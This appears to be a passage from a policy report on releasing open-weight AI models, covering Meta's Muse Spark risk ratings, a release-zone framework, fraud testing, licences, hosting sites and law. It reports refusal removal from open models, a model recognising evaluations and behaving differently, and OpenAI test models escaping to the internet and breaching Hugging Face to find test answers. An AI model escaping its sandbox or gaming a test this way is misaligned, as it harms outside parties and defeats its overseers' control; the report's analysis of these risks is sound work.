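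The image and audio evaluation measured how the published models, with their safety training intact, responded to harmful requests. The variants without refusals were tested only on weapons and hacking. The company's account therefore doesn't show how well an altered Inkling could, for example, pick out the most damaging pages in a collection of stolen scans.

### Muse Spark, closed in April and open in October

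Meta kept the first Muse Spark closed in April 2026, though The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* reports that the company's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, already planned to open later versions. Meta's criteria at the time are in its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which rates a model's risk before safeguards as "moderate or lower", "high" or "critical". A model is high-risk if releasing it could substantially contribute to a catastrophe in one of the ways Meta has identified, such as a small group with little expertise making a chemical weapon. Meta may still release such a model if safeguards bring the risk down to moderate or lower.

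How much a safeguard counts depends on how the model is released. For a closed model, Meta considers attackers who try to trick it through the programming interface. For open weights, it also considers attackers who train the model further. Meta says it will train the model in the dangerous subject to estimate how capable it could become, which is the same idea as OpenAI's worst-case test.

Meta's ratings rose between the first two versions.

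| Version | Access | Chemical and biological risk before safeguards | Hacking risk before safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark, April 2026 | Meta's products, API preview for selected partners | Likely high | Moderate or lower |
| Muse Spark 1.1, July 2026 | Meta's products and a developer API | High | High not ruled out |

The April ratings come from Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* and the July ones from Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026). On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking problems, the share solved at the first attempt rose from 65.4% for Muse Spark to 92.9% for Muse Spark 1.1. But the newer model scored only 0.5% on a set of long attacks across several machines, compared with 26% for GPT-5.5. In both cases Meta concluded that its safeguards reduced the remaining risk to moderate or lower. Those safeguards included refusals and systems that detect persistent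 abusers and monitor users' behaviour over time. The detection and monitoring systems work only on a company's own servers.

Muse Spark was rated high for biology, but it was not far ahead of open models. When Meta tested it on the hardest steps in creating a biological threat, it scored 50.0, compared with 56.3 for the best of three unnamed open models. On the equivalent chemical test, it led by 66.7 to 53.3. By marginal risk alone, releasing its weights would have added no risk on the biological test. Meta's threshold instead counts outcomes that people without general-purpose AI could not bring about with existing tools. That baseline does not rise when another company publishes a model, so it avoids the problem in the invented example.

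In August, Meta announced that it would release weights for a version of Muse Spark within weeks, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI*. Meta published Muse Spark Open on 15 October, three days after introducing the stronger Muse Wonder, which it kept closed. TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* reports that Wang cited security and performance as the reasons Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology.

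According to PyTorch, Meta gave version 1.2 extra safety training before releasing its weights, to make the model more robust when run without external guardrails. Meta said the model had "strong safeguards" and met the release thresholds in its Superintelligence Scaling Framework. In the spring, Meta had used a different name for the framework. It referred readers to the model card for detailed results.

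The announcement does not explain how Meta decided it could publish the weights. Three months earlier, Meta had rated Muse Spark 1.1 high-risk in chemistry and biology before safeguards, and could not rule out the same rating for hacking. If the spring criteria still applied, Meta must have judged either that Muse Spark Open stays below the high-risk threshold even after hostile fine-tuning, or that its new safety training would survive such fine-tuning. It would be surprising for a newer version of the same model to stay below the threshold, and safety training that survived would be a considerable advance, given how quickly people have removed refusals from other open models. Meta may also have changed its criteria along with the name.

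A full evaluation report could settle this. Meta promised one "soon", and its spring framework called for a prompt update whenever a model moved from closed to open release. By early December, seven weeks after the release, there was no clear sign of the report. The equivalent report in April appeared about three weeks after the launch.

Testing before release is less reliable when a model recognises a test, because it may then behave differently. Apollo Research found that the April version of Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any model it had tested before. Meta found that this affected the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous abilities or influenced the decision to launch.

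### The framework from Concordia AI and Z.AI

OpenAI, Thinking Machines and Meta each used their own rules. The framework that Tse and colleagues published in November 2026 is an attempt at rules that any developer of advanced open models could use. They judge a release on four dimensions:

- **Deployment environment:** where and under what oversight people will run the model.
- **Threat source:** who or what could cause harm with it, including attackers, careless users and faults in the model itself.
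- **Enabling capability:** what the model can do once a well-resourced attacker has fine-tuned it.
- **Societal resilience:** how well a society can prevent harm or recover from it.

The first three factors determine how much risk a release creates, and the fourth, resilience, determines how much of that risk a society can absorb. A model crosses the threshold when the risk exceeds what the society can absorb. For a small computer-use agent, resilience would include banks' checks on new payees and websites' limits on new accounts. The same agent could therefore be acceptable in a country with strong checks and unacceptable in one without them. But a download is available everywhere, and Tse and colleagues do not settle which country's resilience should be used to set the threshold.

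Some people want lower capability thresholds for open models than for closed ones, because an ability that is tolerable in a hosted model can be too dangerous in an open one. The provider of a hosted model can reduce the danger by filtering requests and closing accounts. With an open model, teams with resources like a developer's can also alter the weights and share the altered copies with people who would never change the weights themselves.

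The framework sorts models into three zones.

| Zone | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even for copies with the safeguards removed | Publish the weights |
| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only with safeguards from the developer and hosting sites | Restrict access or widen it in stages |
| Red | The model crosses a red line for a severe risk | Suspend or postpone the release |

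Open and closed models differ most in the yellow zone, where a company can often release a closed model with strict monitoring. For an open model, Tse and colleagues suggest that the developer provide access without publishing the weights, and they cite Z.AI's staged release of GLM-5.3 as an example. If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, other organisations have to limit the damage.

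To address risks that build up in small steps, they also recommend that developers periodically review whether the combined effect of past releases calls for a different threshold, and repeat the relevant tests after any important change to the training data, the model, its tools or the form of release. Meta would therefore have had to test Muse Spark again before releasing its weights, because that would change the form of release.

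They also recommend matching the amount of testing to how a model compares with the best closed models, which partly undoes this. Open models that exceed the best closed ones would get the most intensive tests, and models well below them would get lighter ones. If the best closed models keep improving, open models that stay a year behind would always qualify for light testing, however capable they became. The red lines should eventually catch such models, but only if someone runs the tests that would show a model had crossed one.

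The framework has no formula for combining the dimensions. Tse and colleagues ask for a "holistic judgment", so two developers could place the same model in different zones without either making an obvious mistake. Z.AI also benefits from lenient judgments about its own models. Critics can still use the framework to ask a developer specific questions, such as which zone it chose and whether it tested a version without refusals.

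### Whether the tests covered fraud, surveillance and bulk accounts

These tests mostly cover biology and hacking, but much of the misuse that depends on a model's ability to read and click is fraud, surveillance and account abuse. The table shows which of these misuses the developers name in their published reports.

| Test | Fraud | Surveillance | Bulk accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss worst-case study | No | No | No |
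| Inkling | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| Muse Spark, April 2026 | Scam conversations in text | Not named | Named as a threat, but no test named |

Thinking Machines does not list its broad misuse prompts, so some may well have concerned fraud. But those prompts would mainly show whether the model agrees to help, not how useful its help would be.

Meta tested most extensively for fraud. Charlemagne Labs, an outside company, tested whether Muse Spark could persuade a victim to do something such as click a link or install software. The 852 scenarios ranged from romance scams to messages aimed at sophisticated targets. Another AI model played the victim, with secret instructions to be sceptical. A judge model scored how believable and consistent the scammer was, and for how many of five turns it kept up the pretence.

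Muse Spark scored 57.3 out of 100, ahead of the open models Kimi K2.5 (54.0), GLM-5 (52.5), Qwen3 (47.2) and DeepSeek V3 (41.2). A length limit cut off half of Kimi K2.5's replies, so its real ability may be higher. Meta concluded that Muse Spark's small lead would not allow fraud on a catastrophic scale. Real people may react differently from a simulated victim.

In the same scenarios, the April model, Muse Spark, complied with 68.8% of the scam requests on its own, but with at most 0.4% inside Meta's assistant, which has additional guardrails. The downloadable Muse Spark Open lacks those guardrails, though its extra safety training may have replaced some of their effect for people who don't modify the model.

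Charlemagne Labs also worked out what limits real scam operations and found that AI could help most with other parts of the work, such as hacking or researching victims. Meta suggests that general tests of web search and computer use can stand in for tests of victim research. Meta's framework lists an AI that creates and manages tens of thousands of accounts as something that could enable catastrophic fraud. The cybersecurity part of the April report covers knowledge questions, hacking challenges, scam conversations, refusals and insecure code, but includes no test in which the model opens or runs accounts.

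The red lines that Tse and colleagues adopt leave a similar gap. They cover hacking, biological and chemical risks, large-scale manipulation, and loss of control over AI. A large enough fraud might count as manipulation, but a security service could use a model to search its camera archive without crossing any of them.

### What a focus on catastrophe leaves out

Developers have a good reason to start with biology and hacking. One successful biological attack could kill many people, and nobody could undo it, whereas a bank can sometimes reverse a fraudulent payment. Meta's framework explicitly covers only outcomes that are plausible, catastrophic, impossible without general-purpose AI, and either immediate or irreversible. Ordinary fraud falls outside it because it isn't catastrophic and usually doesn't require general-purpose AI. Surveillance that slowly makes people afraid to protest may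 also fall outside it, because the harm may be neither immediate nor irreversible. Meta says it handles such harms through other processes, but most of these no longer apply to a user who has downloaded the model.

Tests built around rare, severe attacks are also poorly suited to harms that come from large numbers of small ones. They concentrate on the success rate $p$ in the formula for marginal risk, but for fraud the number of attempts $N$ can matter more, and it depends on price and convenience. In the phone tests by Sun and colleagues, the closed Gemini 3.1 Pro completed slightly more harmful tasks than the small open agent GUI-Owl, so comparing success rates alone would show no added risk from GUI-Owl. At Gemini's price in those tests, however, $100 would buy a fraudster about 400 successes, and the provider could close the account sooner. GUI-Owl could match that total in about eight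 hours on the fraudster's own graphics card and then keep running. Wallace and colleagues list the ease of running a model among the factors their scores left out.

Removing a model's refusals, the central step in a worst-case test, also reveals less here, because a thief's request to read an invoice looks the same as an accountant's. The model's ordinary scores for reading documents and operating a computer therefore roughly measure what it could do for a criminal. Developers publish those scores as selling points and seldom discuss them as evidence of risk.

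Better tests would not be hard to build, since researchers have already made most of the parts. A developer could remove its model's refusals and have it search invented company files for damaging material, work out where photographs were taken, link several accounts to one person, and open accounts on imitation websites. It could then compare the results with those of older open models, ordinary scripts and paid workers, and report the cost of each success as well as the success rate. Kimi K3 already provides a usable baseline for photographs. It placed 16.7% of Anthropic's test pictures within a kilometre of the right spot, so a new open model that placed 24% would get about seven more right in every hundred.

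It is less clear how the developer should act on the results. None of these companies has said how large an increase in strangers located or fraudulent accounts opened would be too large, and some of the harm would fall on people in countries where the developer has no staff or users to report it. A developer that found a large increase could keep the model on its own servers or publish only a smaller version. If it published the model anyway, it could at least share the results with banks and large websites first, so that they could tighten their checks against agents.

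## Staged access, licences, hosting sites and law

Z.AI gave defenders some warning in August 2026 by releasing GLM-5.3 in stages because of the model's hacking capabilities. Staged release is a control outside the model, as are licences, hosting sites' rules, checks by companies that rent out computing power, and the law.

| Control | Whom it binds | What it can detect | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
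| Staged release | People who want early access | Dangerous abilities, abuse of the hosted service | At publication of the weights |
| Licence | Companies that could lose a lawsuit | Nothing by itself | At users who ignore it or never see it |
| Hosting site | People who upload or download there | Labelled copies and reported ones | At copies kept elsewhere |
| Computing provider | Customers who lack the hardware | Identity and payment, plus requests if it runs the model | At models that fit on the user's own machine |
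| Law | Mostly large developers | Mainly what developers report | At small, foreign or anonymous actors |

### GLM-5.3 and its altered version

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings, then access widened, including through the API, and the weights came last. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI as saying that, to his knowledge, no Chinese lab had previously given safety publicly as a reason for delaying open weights. The weights appeared on 25 August, three days early, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*, an Italian analysis of the release.

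Six days later Abliteration, a Palo Alto startup, launched a version of GLM-5.3 without most of its refusals. Wright (2026) reports in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* that the company advertises the model for offensive hacking and security tests that other models refuse. The model still refuses to write about child sexual abuse or self-harm. Customers reach it through a web page or an API, and the company had not yet introduced robust identity checks, according to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*. A co-founder says the aim is to help defenders by letting them imitate attackers.

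Any work Z.AI did on refusals during the delay therefore protected against this startup's customers for less than a week. Using the delay to repair software gives longer-lasting protection, because an altered model can't exploit a flaw that no longer exists. Z.AI published a ledger of 2,436 flaws that its models had found in 269 open-source projects, more than 1,000 of them critical or highly serious. It also offered to scan other projects for their maintainers.

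Eleven days is a short time to fix them. Suppose, as an invented example, that maintainers and users together repair half of the remaining flaws every 30 days. The share repaired by the time the weights came out would be

$$1 - 0.5^{11/30} \approx 0.22.$$

After 90 days it would be 88%. Z.AI's actual record may be better than the first figure, because the ledger also covers its earlier models and maintainers may have known about some of the flaws for months.

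A longer delay would also have left time for independent tests before release. The US government's CAISI published its report on GLM-5.3 in late September, about a month after Z.AI released the weights. According to Tom's Hardware, CAISI found that the model could fully automate attacks at a level similar to Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Z.AI could have considered this finding if the weights had still been private. OpenAI and Anthropic don't have to finish testing before a release of weights because, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, they keep their strongest hacking models on their own servers and require organisations to register.

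Staged release does less against misuse that relies on a model reading documents or clicking through websites. Banks and websites could use the time between stages to tighten their checks, but a company whose contracts have already been stolen can't use it to stop the thief from reading them with a model.

Z.AI released GLM-5.3-Flash, the smaller sibling that also accepts images, differently. It first offered the model free and anonymously on OpenRouter as "Ox Alpha", and for days people didn't know who had made it. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#24)*, describe this as a way of building publicity. Z.AI was still hosting the model at this stage, so it could in principle have watched for abuse. By 2 September people had downloaded Flash 441,348 times, nearly five times as often as GLM-5.3. Flash's licence also had fewer conditions than GLM-5.3's. Anthropic found that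 Flash, too, could combine known software flaws into a working attack, for about $20.

### Hosted fine-tuning as a stage

After offering a model through an API and before releasing its weights, a developer could add a stage in which customers fine-tune the model on the developer's servers. Suppose a customer uploads thousands of recordings of an agent opening accounts at one bank. The developer could ask what the recordings are for, test the retrained model and delete it if the answer was unconvincing. If the weights were already public, the customer could fine-tune the model without anyone else seeing the recordings.

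This stage would also show the developer what customers want to teach the model and how quickly training on ordinary business data weakens its refusals, which tests before release can't show. If the results were bad, the developer could decide not to release the weights.

Tse and colleagues note that customers can override safeguards through hosted fine-tuning too. Inspecting the training examples is not enough to prevent this, because recordings of an agent filling in forms look much the same whether the forms are for fraud or payroll. The developer would have to test each retrained model and keep monitoring its use. Customers would lose privacy, since the developer would hold both their training data and their screenshots.

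### Commercial and safety conditions in licences

A licence gives people permission to use and copy a model on certain conditions. Some conditions protect the developer's income, for example by requiring large companies to pay. Others forbid harmful uses such as fraud or surveillance. Meta's older Llama licences had both kinds, requiring companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get a separate agreement and everyone to follow an acceptable use policy.

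GLM-5.3-Flash uses the MIT licence, which contains neither kind of condition. It lets people use, change and sell copies as long as they keep the copyright notice and licence text. Apache 2.0 is similar, but adds patent terms and requires people to mark files they change. Brand and Lambert reported in September 2026 that Google and Meta had switched to Apache 2.0 for their open models. If Meta also used Apache 2.0 for Muse Spark Open the next month, using that model for fraud would break criminal law but not the licence.

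Many leading Chinese developers moved to the permissive MIT or Apache 2.0 licences in 2025, after DeepSeek did so with R1. In 2026, however, Moonshot AI began to require a commercial agreement from anyone who sells access to Kimi K3 or fine-tunes it for customers. The licence for MiniMax M3, another Chinese model, has a revenue threshold and a list of prohibited uses.

GLM-5.3's licence mixes the two kinds. It follows the MIT text almost word for word but requires some companies to pass a security review by Z.AI before any commercial use. This requirement applies to companies that sell access to the model and, with their affiliates, have revenue above $10 billion over any 12 months. It does not cover finished products with the model built in, or services that only pass requests to another host.

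The security review requirement depends on a company's revenue, which is a poor guide to danger. It applies to a few giant cloud companies, which probably have the best security teams already, and leaves out small hosts. A startup founded in 2025, such as Abliteration, is very unlikely to reach the threshold. According to noze, the licence also allows people to modify the model and sell the result, which is what Abliteration did.

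Even a licence that clearly bans fraud would be hard to enforce. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) explains that such licences rest on copyright, which may not protect a model's weights. The paper also cites an argument that developers can't sue downstream users for violations, and that people who redistribute a model have no duty to enforce its terms. Private companies will probably comply anyway to avoid the legal risk. A use restriction might therefore stop a marketing firm from running thousands of fake accounts, but it would do little to deter an extortion gang that already faces prison.

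### Use restrictions in derivatives

A restriction can also disappear from view as people modify and republish a model. The modified model keeps the original's abilities because they are in the weights, but the restriction is in a text file or licence field that the next person has to copy by hand. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, measured how often restrictions disappear this way on Hugging Face.

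The researchers collected records of 2.14 million model repositories in October 2025 and reconstructed about 1.03 million links between parent models and the models derived from them, including fine-tuned models, compressed copies and merges of several models. They then took 1,916 original models whose licences restricted use on ethical grounds and traced 133,812 of their descendants through up to ten steps of derivation. A program classified each licence. It found 91% of the restrictive licences, and 96% of the licences it marked as restrictive were in fact restrictive.

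The share of descendants that still showed a restriction halved every 1.31 steps, a fall of about 80% over three steps. Llama, Mistral and Qwen models followed broadly the same pattern.

Xu and colleagues also asked whether an outsider could still work out from public information which restrictions applied. After one step, this was possible for 38% of models. The share rose above half at some points between the second and fourth steps, then fell to 26% at the sixth and 9% at the seventh. Missing information was the main cause, but ambiguous terms also became more common among models that had some information.

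Merged models can also lose the licence restrictions of their parents. When one parent had a restriction and another did not, 6.6% of the merged models had a permissive licence, compared with 4.5% when all the parents with a known licence had restrictions. The difference is small, and the age of the repositories may explain part of it.

The study measured which restrictions people can see, but not how they use the models. A restriction may still apply in law after its text has disappeared, and a user who never saw it may do no harm. But a small firm that downloads a document-reading model several steps removed from the original often has no way to find out that the first developer banned use for surveillance.

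The loss is not inevitable in open projects. Xu and colleagues compared the models with Python software packages, which list their dependencies in machine-readable form. Licence terms weakened there too, but did not collapse similarly at greater distances. They also simulated two rules for a hosting site. Automatically copying a parent model's licence to its child helped only if the site enforced the rule almost everywhere, because many families of models have no stated licence to copy. Requiring every uploader to declare a licence helped even with moderate enforcement.

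### What hosting sites can do

Licences give hosting sites grounds to act. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) recounts that Hugging Face removed models related to the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in 2022 and 2023, and that its staff publicly cited a section of the underlying licence.

A site can also make people apply before they download a model, which some developers on Hugging Face already require, according to *When Models Meet Users* (2026). The site and the developer then know which account downloaded a copy. But this works badly with a permissive licence such as MIT or Apache 2.0, because anyone approved may lawfully upload the files somewhere that doesn't require an application.

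Labels help people identify copies of a model. Z.AI's model card, *GLM-5.3*, links to 3 fine-tuned versions and 37 compressed ones. Such lists depend largely on what uploaders declare, so someone who wants to hide a model's origin can leave the field blank. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) argues that model cards alone are not enough to govern derivatives.

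Researchers are developing ways to identify a model's parent from the model itself. Similar outputs can show that two models are related but not which came first. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) uses the fact that fine-tuning makes a model assign higher probabilities to its training examples. A child model should inherit this increase from its parent, but the parent should show no trace of the child's later training. A hosting site could use such a test to link an unlabelled upload to its original and restore the missing licence. Tse and colleagues caution that people can defeat tracing methods with some effort.

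If a hosting site removed every model copy it found that no longer refuses requests, people who test their own systems would lose a tool. For agents that operate a screen, requiring an identity check before download would be a reasonable compromise, though testers might object to registering.

A hosting site can't track what people do with a model after they download it, so it depends on reports of misuse. A victim of fraud can rarely say which model wrote the messages, so most useful reports will probably come from researchers and developers. Reports may also come too late. Eight days after Z.AI published GLM-5.3, one outside group's compressed copies alone had 74,544 downloads. Deleting every version from Hugging Face that day would not have removed the copies people had already made.

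### Checks by computing providers

Someone who has the files needs a machine to run them. At four bits per weight, GLM-5.3 takes about 377 gigabytes and GLM-5.3-Flash about 161. Either would fit in a 512-gigabyte desktop like those Meta used to run Muse Spark Open, so a determined person can run a single copy at home. Sorting a large stolen archive quickly or operating a thousand accounts at once takes many more chips, which most people would have to rent.

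What a provider can detect depends on what it rents out. A company that runs the model for its customers sees their requests, as the developer of a closed model does. A company that only rents out chips knows who pays and how many chips they use, but normally not which model they run or why. It could check a customer's identity before renting out enough chips for a frontier model, and keep the records for investigators. That would deter some criminals, but others would use stolen identities or a provider in another country.

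Tse and colleagues argue that after a model is released, the main remaining ways to limit misuse are identity checks and monitoring by hosting platforms and the companies that deploy models. Abliteration is a host, so it could identify its customers and watch for real attacks, but it leaves most moderation to the customers. Customers who dislike one host's checks can move to another, which gives every host a commercial reason to check less.

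MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, points out that US law can reach Hugging Face and the big cloud companies, but that offshore hosts are the hard cases. A legal duty on hosts could remove the advantage that lax ones have within the country. It would also reduce honest users' privacy, since a host that monitors requests for fraud has to process the bank statements and private letters in them. Such a duty would not affect small agents that people run at home.

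### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act, in effect for general-purpose models since August 2025, partly exempts open-source developers. They don't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or information for companies that build on the model, but they still need a copyright compliance policy and must publish a summary of their training data. The exemption applies only if the licence lets people use, change and distribute the model freely, so a clause like the one in GLM-5.3's licence could disqualify a model.

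The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, run adversarial tests on it, report serious incidents and protect it from theft, whether or not the weights are public. Reporting is harder for an open model, because the developer may never hear of an incident on someone else's computer.

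Tse and colleagues explain that people who modify a model take on a developer's duties when their changes significantly affect its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The rough test in the European Commission's 2025 guidelines is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into the original model.

This test works for a company that retrains a model on a large scale, but it misses the most worrying modifications. Removing Llama 3.3's refusals, for example, took a tiny fraction of the computing used to train the model. Microsoft probably also used far less than a third of Qwen's original computing to train Fara1.5 on top of it, although the training greatly improved the model's ability to use a browser. Regulators could still argue that removing refusals changes a model's systemic risk, but the person who did it may be anonymous or outside the EU.

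### State and federal rules in the US

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties but requires incident reports within 72 hours.

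Neither law exempts open weights or forbids anyone to publish them. A large developer has to explain how it handles catastrophic risks but doesn't have to show that its safeguards survive fine-tuning. California counts a risk as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Thousands of small frauds committed with a downloaded agent would usually fall outside this definition, and most developers' tests don't cover them either.

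The federal government has gone further in exempting open models. An executive order of June 2026 asked developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before wider release. The order is voluntary and expressly bars its use to create a licensing system, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*. The framework that followed in August is not public. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the framework covers only closed models and states that it does not restrict open models after release. The tests also exclude Chinese open models, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*.

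Whether the framework applies therefore depends on how a model is released. The closed Muse Spark 1.1 could fall under it, while a version with public weights does not, even though Meta can no longer correct or withdraw that version. Officials told companies in August that they were considering extending the framework to open models (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*). Limits on the use of Chinese models were a separate negotiation about access and procurement (Axios, 2026, *What Trump's AI framework means for China*).

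The US government can test open models once they are public, as CAISI did with GLM-5.3, but it has few ways to act on the results. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) finds that Washington has no legal tool for controlling published weights. A January 2025 rule would have required export licences for the weights of advanced closed models, but not for published weights. The government withdrew it two days before it was due to take effect.

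### China's framework of September 2026

On 14 September 2026 China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. Tse and colleagues report that TC260 wants developers and open-source communities to agree on rules, tell users about the risks and security duties that come with a download, and state which uses they prohibit. These are recommendations, so ignoring them is not in itself illegal. They also rely on the kind of written restriction that Xu and colleagues found disappearing within a few steps.

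Stricter rules are under discussion in China. Cheung and Wang describe a proposal by Chen Bing, a legal scholar at Nankai University, for three tiers of regulation. Developers would register basic models with the state, frontier models would face a security assessment and export controls, and models that bear on national security would mostly stay closed. The Ministry of Commerce has also met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss limits on the most advanced models. As of August, none of this was law. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that observers have predicted a crackdown since DeepSeek's success in January 2025, but open releases have continued.

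*Beyond the Binary* (2026) compares the EU, the US, China and the UK and finds no commonly adopted standard for deciding when or how to release an advanced model openly. Because a model released in one country can be downloaded immediately in others, a developer can follow the rules at home and still supply people in a country with stricter requirements.

### Liability for a modified model

Suppose a developer publishes an agent, a hobbyist removes its refusals, a hosting site distributes the altered copy, and a fraudster uses it to trick a pensioner out of €5,000. The fraudster is clearly responsible but may be impossible to find. It is much less clear whether the pensioner could recover the money from the developer, the hobbyist or the hosting site. Tse and colleagues describe it as an open question who is responsible when people modify a released model for harmful purposes.

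The case against the developer is that it could foresee someone removing the model's refusals, since people do this to almost every popular open model. The developer could reply that two other people made deliberate choices after the release and that the fraudster could have used a different model. The second argument gets stronger as more similar models appear. The liability disclaimer in an MIT or Apache licence doesn't settle the matter, because the pensioner never accepted the licence.

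The hobbyist is closer to the harm and knew which protection was missing, but may have no money and may have intended the copy for security tests. The hosting site's liability probably depends on what it knew. If it had ignored reports that criminals were using this copy, a court would have more reason to blame it than if the copy were one of thousands of unlabelled uploads.

New EU rules on defective products treat software as a product and apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control becomes responsible as its manufacturer. However, the rules exclude free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which may exempt the hobbyist. They cover injury, damaged property and lost data but not purely financial loss, so they wouldn't help the pensioner recover the €5,000.

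Proof would be difficult under any of these rules. The pensioner has messages and perhaps a bank record, but neither identifies the model, let alone the altered copy. Unless investigators seize the fraudster's computer, a claim against the developer or the hobbyist would probably fail before a court considered who should pay.

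## The dispute over defenders, concentration of power and bans

Companies and politicians are arguing about whether developers should publish the weights of the most capable models. The dispute intensified in July 2026, when Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, came close to the best American models. Some officials in the Trump administration reportedly wanted to limit the use of such models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, other tech giants caution against open-source AI ban in open letter* (2026). On 24 July, a group of technology companies responded with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which urges policymakers not to prohibit open weights.

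Lichtenberg (2026) reported in Fortune that the letter had 25 signatories on its first day. It had more than 50 by 28 July, according to State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* (2026). Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 on 2 August, and Microsoft reported more than 270 the next day. Google and OpenAI were not among the first to sign but had joined by 27 July, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Anthropic did not sign.

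Nearly all these companies have money at stake. State of AI points out that Nvidia would sell more chips if thousands of companies ran their own models than if a few providers served everyone, and that Microsoft sells access to both open and closed models. Among the other signatories, Hugging Face distributes open models and DoorDash uses Chinese ones. Companies that sell closed models, including Anthropic, would gain if the US government restricted their cheaper foreign competitors. Amazon has interests on both sides, since it signed the letter and is Anthropic's largest investor.

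### Whether openness helps defenders

In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agent used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's machines. It then collected credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. To reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events, Hugging Face first tried leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* names Claude Opus and Fable among these models.

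Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours work that would usually take days. The stolen credentials in the log also stayed inside the company. This is a good example of the letter's argument that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'.

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its own closed models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, had carried out the intrusion during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI had reduced their refusals and left out its usual filters for the test. The models found an unknown flaw that let them reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. The signatories' warning that closed models are not inherently safe therefore applies here too. But the case is not evidence of how much open weights help attackers, because the attacker did not use them.

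Supporters of closed models can reply that defenders don't need public weights, because a provider can check who a security team is and give it a model that refuses less. OpenAI did this for Hugging Face, but only after the attack. With such access beforehand, Hugging Face might not have needed GLM-5.2, though it would have had to send the stolen credentials to another company. A gated download would avoid that problem for organisations with enough chips to run the model. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an incident, but adds that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

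Attackers use Chinese models as well. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China cite public reports of breaches at several large South Korean banks in September and October 2026. The attacker reportedly used an open-source hacking tool with a DeepSeek model. DeepSeek also offers its models through an API, so the attacker may not have needed the weights.

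Providers could help settle the question by publishing how often their safeguards block real security teams and how long approval takes. It would be harder to find out how many attackers succeeded only because they could download a model, since investigators would have to recover the attackers' machines, or at least their software, in a fair number of cases.

### Amodei's argument about biology, and how fraud differs

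Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered the letter on 27 July in a statement on Anthropic's website. He agrees that open weights widen access and strengthen competition in some uses, and he calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. But he disputes that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he worries that a capable enough model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. For comparison, he cites Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that sped up Covid-19 vaccine development.

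Amodei presents this as a worry that should be tested, and it does not mean that attackers have the advantage everywhere. Much depends on how soon defenders can respond and whether their response lasts. The table gives a rough comparison.

| Misuse | Time to respond | Does a fix last? | Can victims recover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack through a software flaw | Days to months | Yes, where people install it | Often, at a cost |
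| Engineered pandemic | Years, in Amodei's view | Partly, because viruses change | Many could not |
| Fraud and bulk accounts | Days to weeks | Rarely, because fraudsters adapt | Sometimes |
| Sorting of stolen files | Too late after the theft | – | Rarely, once secrets are out |

Fraud and account abuse resemble software attacks in speed. A bank can delay payments to new recipients within days, and a website can limit new accounts. But there is no single flaw to repair, so fraudsters can change their story or move to a less careful site. Volume is also a problem. Suppose a filter stops 80% of fraudulent messages, and agents then let fraudsters send ten times as many. To keep the number of messages that get through the same, the filter would have to stop a share $c$ such that

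$$10 \times (1 - c) = 1 - 0.80, \quad \text{so } c = 0.98.$$

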